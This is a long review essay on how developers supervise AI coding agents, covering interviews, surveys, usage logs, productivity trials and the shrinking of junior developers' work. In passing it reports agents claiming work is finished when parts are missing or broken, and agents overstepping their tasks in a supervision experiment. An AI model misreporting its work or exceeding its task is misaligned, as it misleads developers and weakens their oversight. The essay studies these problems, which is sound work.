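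The seniors who read the juniors' prompts spotted some bad habits, such as prompting repeatedly without reading the answers, but they were less reliable at judging who understood the problem. One senior thought that a junior's plain-language prompts hinted at familiarity with React, the website's framework, and that another junior's short technical prompts had often led that junior astray. But the second junior fixed all three bugs, while the first fixed two. Another senior pointed out that a prompt history doesn't show whether the junior read the agent's output, which is a problem for the researchers' proposal that teams review prompts along with code.

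### Experienced developers under observation

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how experienced developers behave. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. The 13 had between 3 and 25 years' experience and brought their own tasks. In choosing them, the researchers focused on people who had taken up AI because their workplace required it.

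Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new, and all eleven controlled the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, and the others revised a plan the agent had drafted or had it polish theirs. They typically gave the agent one or two steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another described a feature for scoring annotations, listed the steps, and told the agent to do only the first. These developers kept control of the planning even though they had not freely chosen the tool, which supports the point that developers still have many decisions to make when a tool is mandated.

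Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Three others were working outside theirs, and they let the agent lead the implementation without necessarily reading its code. They monitored its decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them refused to let it install extra packages. So experienced developers also give up some control in unfamiliar code, and the gap between juniors and seniors is probably smaller than Feng and colleagues' interviews suggest, though this evidence comes from only three people.

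Huang and colleagues count all of this as control, and on that basis they say that professionals don't vibe code. But a developer who blocks a package without reading the code is making a decision about code they don't understand. The 13 participants also had to think aloud while researchers asked them questions, and few people would accept a change unread in those conditions. Agents have improved since then, and the developers who did best in Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen's study hardly looked at source code.

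For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 249 replied. The 99 whose answers they analysed unsurprisingly enjoyed using agents, rating their enjoyment at 5.1 out of 6 on average. But even these enthusiasts were reluctant to hand over decisions. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for high-level planning, 13 said they were suitable, and nobody thought agents could replace human decision-making.

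### One AI company's own staff

Anthropic (2025) studied its own staff, who had even more reason to like the tools. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

Employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They may have interpreted the phrase differently, some as no checking and others as allowing a light check. They delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to verify, and kept design and anything that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. Several said that what they delegated kept changing, which is consistent with the transcripts. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and design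 and planning grew from 1% of use to 10%. These figures don't show that engineers handed over decisions, since an engineer can discuss a plan with Claude and still make the decision herself.

Many employees now worked on things they would once have avoided. Back-end engineers, for example, built user interfaces. They also got less practice. One employee used to learn a tool by exploring every setting and could then answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that is irrelevant to the problem, but Claude often went straight to the problem. Some employees occasionally did a task by hand to stay sharp. Another was sure their skills were fading but didn't mind, because they no longer needed them and expected to be able to get them back.

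The same task can widen the range of work an engineer does and deprive her of practice. If she has Claude build an interface she couldn't have built herself, she gets a useful interface but may learn very little about building one. That is a loss if she would otherwise have learned to build it, rather than leaving it to a colleague.

Some employees' contact with colleagues changed, though about half of those interviewed said collaboration with their team hadn't. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that juniors came by less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. Feng and colleagues heard similar accounts, including one from a junior whose mentor finished by suggesting ChatGPT for any further questions. But juniors still asked people why a colleague had made a particular decision, because often only that colleague knew the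 reason, which is consistent with Naur's account of programming.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its *Claude at Work Survey* of employees wasn't anonymous, since the first question asked for the respondent's name. About half the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels. The rest were contacted by direct message, which 31% of recipients answered. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. Employees had good reason to praise the product under these conditions, so their complaints are easier to believe than the 50% productivity gain they reported.

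The study is also out of date. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and one engineer had written no code for five months. In October the head of the company's platform engineering team said that Claude wrote all of the team's code, according to the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*. The team's engineers still design the systems and decide how to verify the result. Claude already repairs the team's tests without human involvement, and the team is exploring whether to let agents change the main codebase the same way, though its managers are cautious.

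The fullest update, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything these agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. If both figures are about right, employees leave a lot of the output unread. Much of it may not need reading, but employees can no longer check everything as closely as they described in 2025.

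The software engineer Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study doesn't cover whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This matters for control because a company that treats an idle agent as waste will press people to answer faster, leaving them less time to think about what they approve.

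Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. This doesn't mean the lost contact has returned, since bigger companies usually hold more meetings and Anthropic tripled in size over the year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Meetings also can't replace the quick questions juniors used to ask at a senior's desk.

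Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing, since it was expected to list on the stock market soon. A company about to sell shares benefits from showing that its product transforms work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. The changes are therefore not confined to Anthropic, although all 58 companies use Claude.

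### More ambitious work and lost authorship

Some developers in these studies are delighted with the tools. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents, who has a disability and a career of more than 25 years, can write software again because of agents. Anthropic's employees estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. One employee had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited instead: "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." Some junior developers in Feng and colleagues' study used the time they saved to discuss design with coworkers.

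Others feel that the work is no longer theirs. An Anthropic engineer with 25 years' experience called the change the end of an era, because feeling competent at programming was a large part of their satisfaction at work. When the researchers praised a junior for speed on the debugging task, the junior replied that Cursor had done the work. Another junior had felt "like a fraud" after using Cursor at a programming contest. A back-end engineer at Anthropic built a complex interface that surprised the company's designers, and told them, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it."

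In Feng and colleagues' interviews, two junior developers still felt they had accomplished something when they had taken part in the design. Another said that finishing quickly didn't feel good when the agent did the design as well as the coding. If these juniors are typical, a developer's sense of authorship depends more on making the decisions than on typing the code, and the careful planners whom Huang and colleagues watched have found a way to keep it. But a bigger part in the design doesn't restore the absorption of reworking code by hand, which some of Anthropic's engineers miss.

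The juniors' average rating of their ability to code without AI also fell, from 3.9 out of 5 before the debugging task to 3.3 afterwards. Six of the ten lowered their rating, including all three who had started at 5. But nobody did the task without AI, so the drop can't be attributed to the agent. Half an hour with a bug that gives no error message could lower anyone's confidence, and the three who started at 5 couldn't have rated themselves any higher afterwards.

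These studies can't show whether delight or loss is more common among developers, because each drew on a particular group: volunteers at an AI company, GitHub users interested in AI, or people the researchers reached through LinkedIn and personal contacts. But even a few interviews are enough to show that not all developers are glad to stop writing code, and that not all who stop are miserable. In all three studies, developers wanted to keep making the design decisions, including some with good reason to promote the tools. This finding is more credible because the studies recruited participants in different ways.

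### Developers with less power to choose

Most of the satisfied developers could arrange their work as they liked. An experienced engineer at Anthropic can choose to do a task by hand when there is time, but many developers don't have that choice.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, from discussions up to September 2025 that mentioned "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Some posters said their employers had imposed AI tools without giving them a meaningful choice. Others said they had lost control of their time because colleagues delegated work to AI and left them to check it. One team of six reviewers received 30 code changes a day, and a reviewer complained of being the first human to look at the code. Searching for "AI slop" was bound to turn up complaints, so the posts illustrate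 these problems but don't measure how common they are among developers.

Srinivasa Desikan (2026), a researcher who used to work in the technology industry, argues in the essay *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that a developer's standing in the profession shapes how AI affects their work. At the top is Simon Willison, who chooses his own projects and hours. He runs four agents at once and is worn out by about eleven in the morning. Near the bottom is a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code". His manager gives him instructions and he passes them on to the AI. He grieved that a skill he had spent years acquiring was now available to anyone, and worried that the next model would make his job unnecessary.

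Willison and the junior developer both work with agents all day and find it hard. But Willison decides what the agents build, and he can stop when he is tired. The junior's job looks like Braverman's separation of planning from execution in that his manager does the planning, but the agent does the execution, so little of either is left for him.

Srinivasa Desikan extends the argument to the world economy. He argues that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and to live in the Global North. Engineers in cities such as Bangalore owe their place in the industry to demand for cheap code, which is the work a company can most easily give to an agent. A senior developer in California who delegates her coding can spend the time on design, but an engineer in Bangalore who works from a client's specification may never have been responsible for design, and he could lose the contract if the client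 gives the coding to an agent.

This is a plausible account of who gains, but the evidence for it over-represents the people at the top. Srinivasa Desikan draws on engineers' own writing, more than four million posts and comments from Hacker News and Reddit, and conversations with friends and former colleagues. He notes that Hacker News leans towards founders and senior people. Huang and colleagues' survey included 29 developers in Asia, but people who reply to a survey about AI projects on GitHub are unlikely to be typical of developers at outsourcing firms. Researchers could test the account better by interviewing the client's developers and the offshore team on one project about the same design decisions, asking who made each one, who could have changed it, and who got the blame when it went wrong.

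## Surveys and usage records on control, satisfaction and self-doubt

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents. They wanted to find out how many enjoy working with agents and how many approve code they don't understand, which interviews can't show. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

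The researchers recruited 124 of these people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and referrals, and the other 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Everyone could claim six dollars, which attracted bots and people who rushed. The researchers rejected 380 of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed in under 13 minutes. They probably rejected some honest people who read fast, but the main results pointed the same way in both groups. The survey also excluded anyone who had tried agents and given them up, which is a bigger problem because it probably made the answers more favourable than those of developers in general.

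### Less work, but tiring supervision

Most respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents reduced their workload (83%), reduced the mental effort their tasks required (72%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%). But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. They gave these ratings most often to making sense of code that wasn't their own (59%), keeping track of what had changed in different files or sessions (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

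Half of the respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five demanding activities. For example, a developer who used to spend a day on a feature and now spends two hours checking an agent's version has less work, but those two hours may be harder than any part of the old day. Bainbridge expected automation to leave people with the hardest part of the job. Agents add to the difficulty when they report work as finished but parts are missing or broken, which 41% of respondents often saw.

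Half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A developer who does this has the authority to refuse the code but can't explain the reasoning behind it, so she has only part of what agency requires. Many respondents seem to feel this, since 46% worried about being held responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

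"Sometimes" could mean once a month or five times a day, so the answer doesn't show how much of this code reaches users. Before agents existed, developers also approved code they only half understood. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which reviewers struggled most with understanding code changes. Those reviewers could ask the colleague who wrote the code, but with an agent's code there may be nobody who knows why it was written that way.

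### More enjoyment and less satisfaction

Wu and colleagues also asked how strongly respondents agreed with nine statements about their work, and correlated the answers with how demanding respondents found each of the ten activities and how often they ran into each of 12 problems with agents. Of the 198 correlations, 90 were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results, so perhaps four or five of the 90 are false positives.

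One of the activities was monitoring agents while doing other tasks, and one of the statements was that agents had reduced the respondent's satisfaction with the work. The researchers measured the association between the two with Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings of the same people and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Rho was 0.337, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.201 to 0.466.

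The correlation between finding monitoring more demanding and being less satisfied is modest, with a rho of 0.337. If two respondents were picked at random, the one who found monitoring more demanding would also be the less satisfied one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. The 61% figure assumes that both feelings follow a bell curve. Many people who find monitoring demanding are no less satisfied than before.

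The same activity had a slightly stronger correlation (0.371) with self-doubt, measured by the statement that other people's productivity with agents made respondents doubt their own way of working. A developer can feel this doubt without any loss of skill, just because a colleague seems to be shipping twice as much.

Supervising agents may wear people down, but people who are already unhappy at work may also find everything more demanding. If unhappiness were the whole explanation, people who found supervision demanding should also have reported less enjoyment and less ownership of their code. But only 5 of the 88 correlations involving enjoyment or ownership were significant, compared with 73 of the 88 involving reduced satisfaction, self-doubt, worry about jobs and pressure to keep up. This isn't conclusive, because some people give high ratings to everything, which would strengthen the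 correlations with negative statements and hide those with positive ones.

About a quarter of respondents (49 of 198) agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Both can be true because coding is only part of the work. A developer might enjoy seeing an agent build a password-reset page in ten minutes, then spend the afternoon reviewing changes made by three agents. One respondent said that fatigue felt different over a long week after the shift "from actively writing code to mostly reviewing and editing code". Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with the job demands-resources model from work psychology, in which heavy demands mainly cause strain, while engagement depends on what the job offers, so a job can become more tiring without becoming less enjoyable.

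### Pressure to use AI

Another respondent complained that AI added so many lines to each change that it made more work than it saved, and that "we are very pressured to use it". Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, asked about this kind of pressure in a survey of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Woollacott (2026) reported on 4 November, in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, that nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career. Three in ten said it was already harming their career progression. Their reasons included a lack of hands-on learning and the shift from writing code to managing agents.

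*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026), an October article that appears to describe the same survey, reports that 52% of the developers used AI more often than necessary because their organisation expected it. It also reports that 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and that AI use was becoming a formal performance measure for 58%.

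The 52% figure doesn't support the opening claim of Sugue's article that half of developers use AI *mainly* to show management that they are adopting it. A developer may use AI for good reasons most of the time and add a few pointless prompts because someone is tracking usage. Adaptavist concludes that companies should measure results instead of usage and improve developers' working conditions, but it sells advice on such things and so has an interest in that conclusion. Some answers, such as the wish of 33% to rid the world of AI, are better read as expressions of mood than as considered views.

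In Adaptavist's survey, 40% of respondents, and 52% of women, said AI made software development less enjoyable, while 72% of Wu and colleagues' respondents enjoyed coding more. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users who had volunteered to answer questions about agents for 20 to 30 minutes, while Adaptavist asked developers more broadly. Neither percentage is a good estimate for the whole profession.

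Self-determination theory predicts that people will be less happy with a tool they are forced to use. Among respondents who said that AI use was being forced on them, 61% reported more anxiety about their careers, compared with 54% of all respondents. The gap is small, but the 54% includes the people who felt forced, so the difference between them and the other respondents must be larger. People who already fear for their jobs may also be more likely to say that a company policy forces AI on them.

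Usage records show that engineers are more likely to try an AI coding tool when their colleagues and managers use it, even where nobody mentions being forced to. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied which of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three authors work, started using Copilot CLI, a version of GitHub's agent that developers run from a text terminal. If an engineer's direct manager had used it in the previous two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it that week were 82% higher. If more than a quarter of the engineers under their manager's manager had used it, the odds were roughly three times as high. Seniority and years at the company made far less difference. The engineers may have copied their colleagues or followed a hint from their managers, but similar people also tend to work together,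 and the records can't separate these explanations.

### How much freedom developers give their agents

Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how independently their agents worked in 11 development activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But the answers for every activity covered the whole scale. For example, 13% of developers let the agent plan independently, and 12% closely supervised its testing.

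Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings of agents' freedom, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts an agent with. For example, one developer may trust an agent with tests but not documents, while another does the reverse.

Some of the variation between developers may only reflect differences in how they use rating scales, since two people with the same view can give different scores. The tools may also discourage developers from giving an agent more freedom for some activities than for others. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, so a developer who relaxes them for testing may leave them relaxed when the agent moves on to something riskier.

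How much freedom developers actually give agents can differ from how much they think acceptable. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied the second question among 448 developers at Microsoft, using a scale with five levels:

1. The developer does the work without AI.
2. The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. The AI produces the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
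4. The AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto what it does.
5. The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

The developers wrote in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers onto the scale by majority vote, and two researchers who re-sorted a sample agreed with them closely. Of the answers, 74% stopped at level 3 or below, 10% reached level 4 and 16% reached level 5. Most developers were therefore happy for AI to produce work but wanted to approve it first.

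They were more protective of design and of work with people. The typical answer in both areas was level 2, and many wanted no AI at all in mentoring, learning or sensitive conversations with clients. The odds of accepting a higher level for design and planning were less than half those for writing code (odds ratio 0.42), while the odds for testing, review and security were higher than for writing code (1.67).

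Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model is consistent with the 2.1% in Wu and colleagues' survey, even though these differences between tasks seem to conflict with it. Task type, experience and everything else they measured explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. When they also allowed for differences in developers' general willingness to accept it, the figure rose to 49%. Some of that increase arises because several of a developer's answers often came from the same few sentences, but it is large enough that developers probably do differ more than tasks.

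Developers with more AI experience and those more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy from AI tools. Years of building software made no detectable difference. In JetBrains' survey, senior developers handed over more of their code than juniors did, but that doesn't mean they are more willing to hand over decisions.

Feeling accountable for a task made developers less willing to let AI produce the work at all. They were less willing to let it make decisions on tasks they identified with strongly, and more willing on tasks they found demanding. These effects are modest. If 26% of developers would let AI decide on an average task, the model implies that roughly 22% would do so on a task they identify with more than usual (by one standard deviation), and 30% on one that is more demanding by the same amount. One developer said that much as they loved coding, there was "simply too much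 work to do to want to keep doing it myself". The effect of demand should still worry employers, because a heavier workload would lead developers to give up decisions when they have the least time to check how the agent made them.

The researchers emailed 8,000 developers. Only 15% replied, and the researchers dropped about a third of the replies because the written answers had no usable content. The 448 developers who remain probably care more than most about where AI should be used. They also work for a company that sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, so developers elsewhere may want to keep more of the work for themselves.

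### Checking the code and checking the actions

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67% of those who reviewed code less carefully, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 61% figure may overstate how careless developers are, because it counts anyone who often approved even one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about without close review. For any single type, the share was between 21% and 36%, and approving familiar, low-risk actions this way can be sensible. But developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check less closely when the agent asked permission. Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to approve without close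 review. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear about more such problems and see more permission requests, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

People who do look at a prompt can also misjudge it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Salerno and colleagues' own 18 interviews and survey of 115 practitioners found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since people may be tired of being asked. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions together instead of leaving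 them to each developer's habits.

### What the usage records add

Anthropic has records of what users of Claude Code actually do when the agent asks. Its analysis of February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, as the news site The Decoder reported. Among people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the analysis. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops, and the median turn lasted 45 seconds.)

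Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to. That fits with the 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents who said they watched the agent's output and intervened. The Decoder, however, says in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but 91% of turns still go uninterrupted. Beginners also have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a step when the prompt appears. Experienced users may therefore be exercising about as much control as before in a different way, or they may be exercising less. The logs can't show which, because they don't record whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

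People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group. Those who distrusted the agent and stopped after 20 sessions are not counted as experienced users, so auto-approval would look more common among experienced users even if no one changed their habits.

Default settings also affect the figures. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action unless users changed the settings, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the product to their taste. The company has since made "auto mode", in which a model decides which actions are safe enough to go ahead, the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by the finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts, so that manual review "can become habitual". It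 also reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested.

Developers who approved 97% of requests may still have been paying attention, since a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% if that share were harmless. The approval rate doesn't show how often people refuse harmful requests, which is the better test of attention. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since customers who use auto mode get more work out of the agent. Anthropic may be right that a model checks routine commands better than a bored person does. But a session that runs without manual approval no longer shows that the developer chose to give up that control. Choudhuri and colleagues had warned that defaults would end up deciding how much autonomy AI has.

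These defaults affect much of the working week for many people. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Researchers can check what developers say about reviewing AI-written code against records of their reviews. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 7% said they reviewed changes with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as any others, and 57% said they paid more attention to whether such changes were needlessly large or complex. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Gao and colleagues of pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can comment on before they are merged into a project. Pull requests written partly by AI got fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and developers merged them faster. But the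 AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, and a reviewer can read every line without commenting. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study, which measured reviewers' behaviour more directly. Developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, despite saying they intended to.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known case of developers misjudging their own work is METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

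The developers may have judged how long the work took by how much effort it required. Waiting for a model and skimming its answer is easier than working out a solution, so an hour spent that way can feel shorter. If so, the 72% of Wu and colleagues' respondents who reported less mental effort could easily have believed they were also saving time, even if they were not.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up to the trial that had found a slowdown, this time with newer tools, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, which removed some of the tasks where AI helps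 most.

In a survey of people who had attended an internal Microsoft event about agents, some said that they were completing more pull requests, and developers at the company seem to have been right about this. In a separate analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who started using Claude Code or Copilot CLI in early January 2026 with a statistical forecast of their output without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either. Over nearly four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than forecast (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade.

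The 24% may be too high. The engineers in the comparison group tried neither tool during the whole period. Someone who moved to a project with little coding in February had less reason to try one, and their output would have fallen anyway, making the users look better by comparison. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked their method by pretending the rollout had happened in October 2025 and correctly found no effect, but that check can't detect people whose work changed in the spring. They also found that engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them. They treat this as a correlation, since an engineer with a free week will probably both use the agent more and merge more.

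METR measured the time each task took, whereas the Microsoft study counted merged pull requests per person. An engineer who reviews a design or sits in a meeting while the agent works could take longer over each task and still finish more tasks in a week. A count of merged pull requests doesn't show whether anyone understood the changes, and more changes also mean more code to review. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

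The answers about enjoyment and satisfaction are the most trustworthy part of these surveys, because developers know better than anyone whether they enjoyed their work, even though they can misjudge how fast they did it. Their accounts of how carefully they check an agent's work are much less reliable, because few people like to admit, even anonymously, to approving something they barely looked at. Fewer than 52% of Wu and colleagues' respondents may therefore actually review most of their agents' code carefully, and more than half may have approved code they did not fully understand.

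## Whether junior developers still get the work that builds expertise

Most developers who now review agents' code learned to do this through small jobs that senior colleagues were glad to hand off. Agents can do many of those jobs, so companies have less reason to give them to beginners, or to hire beginners at all.

### One small bug, before and after agents

Suppose customers in Brazil complain that their password-reset links have expired by the time they open them. Before coding agents, a senior developer might have given this bug to the newest person on the team. The job takes him two days. He can't reproduce the bug at first, because the links work for him. After an afternoon of reading, he finds that the server for Brazil stamps each link in local time, while the rest of the program reads the stamp as universal time, which is three hours ahead. A link that should last an hour has therefore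 already expired when it is sent. His fix is one line long, but it breaks a test, and he learns why somebody wrote that test. In review, the senior developer asks whether the same mistake could occur elsewhere, and the junior developer finds it in the code that sends invitations.

With an agent, the senior developer pastes in the customer's complaint, reads a proposed fix twenty minutes later, asks the agent to check for the same bug elsewhere in the code, and merges the change before lunch. Customers benefit, but the junior developer never hears about the bug and gets no practice in reproducing a fault, searching unfamiliar code, giving up a wrong explanation or defending a change to a reviewer.

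The senior used to give the junior such jobs because it saved her time, and he learned as a by-product. Now explaining a job to him takes her longer than having the agent do it, so he loses the practice without anyone intending it. A company that wants him to learn has to deliberately let him spend two days on something an agent could finish in twenty minutes.

The senior could also give the junior the bug and let him hand it to an agent. He would still take the change through review and release, but he would miss most of the diagnosis.

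### What seniors and students in South Korea described

In March 2026 Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each. Six were senior developers with at least six years in the industry, two each from large companies, mid-sized companies and startups. The other eight, whom the researchers call juniors, were students or recent graduates who had not yet entered the profession, though one described an internship. Only the seniors could therefore say from experience what had happened to junior developers' work.

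The seniors said that with AI they could do the routine coding, first-pass debugging and documentation they would once have given to juniors. The bluntest, a startup founder, had let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and had seen no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing a junior did better than a 100,000-won (roughly 70-dollar) Claude subscription. Yet he had started out as a part-time developer doing the same sort of debugging and testing. After only a few months, he can't know the full effect of losing his juniors, because they would have needed years to become seniors.

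A senior at a large electronics company said that he too could now do most of the juniors' tasks himself, but that what juniors did and learned at his company had hardly changed, except that they now had AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect junior work at large companies, while startups assign work in whatever way is most efficient. This is plausible, but the study included only two people from each kind of company, which is too few to establish it.

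One senior developer's team deliberately keeps small jobs for newcomers. A new developer starts with something as trivial as adding a missing full stop to a live product, and takes the change through review and release. This teaches the newcomer how the team changes its software, though it teaches no programming. Later jobs are larger and come without instructions, and eventually the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it.

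The students described losing practice before they joined a company. One had worked through his assignments alone until he found that everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. Because the course graded students against one another, he felt he had no choice but to use it too. Another couldn't recall any professor telling students not to use ChatGPT. A third kept trying not to use it, but did when short of time.

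The student who gave in to the grading curve also compared two courses in which he got the same grade. He felt he had learned much more in machine learning than in deep learning, where he mainly got better at using ChatGPT. This is one student's memory of two different courses, so it is weaker evidence than Yu and Moon suggest when they treat it as nearly a controlled comparison. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, so he may have had less left to learn if he took that course second.

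Yu and Moon also argue that seniors and juniors misread each other's situation. One senior thought juniors could easily use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. He said he would give a lot of credit to applicants who had worked directly with real data, though he had also said that juniors were getting fewer and fewer chances to do such work. Another senior called today's juniors "a bit in-between" and expected children who grow up building things with AI to start at a senior level. A student who also felt in between suspected that those younger people wouldn't notice there was a problem.

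On this account the problem won't correct itself, because the seniors have the power to act but don't see what the juniors see. However, these seniors and students had not worked together, and a senior who reviews a new colleague's code every week should soon notice what the colleague can't do. The founder saw the problem, since he asked who would become the next senior and said nobody had a solution, but he had dismissed his juniors anyway. Cost seems to have influenced him more than misunderstanding did.

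### Payroll records on workers aged 22 to 25

The best evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the US payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, and experienced workers show nothing comparable.

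The exposed occupations behind the 19% gap include accountants, receptionists and customer service staff as well as developers. For developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which also uses ADP records, showed in July 2026 a large decline at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, a blog post about hiring junior engineers, puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20% since late 2022. That number appears to come from the 2025 edition of the research, so it may be out of date. Its similarity to the 19% is a coincidence, because it measures a fall in the number of young developers and the 19% measures a gap between groups of occupations.

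Companies have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI is highest as where it is lowest. So the Korean founder's layoffs are not typical of these American firms, where the people who lose out are mostly those trying to get hired.

The declines were steepest in occupations where people use Claude to carry out tasks for them, rather than to learn or to check their own work. Employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on this kind of use. This is consistent with senior staff delegating junior work to AI, though these occupations differ from others in many ways.

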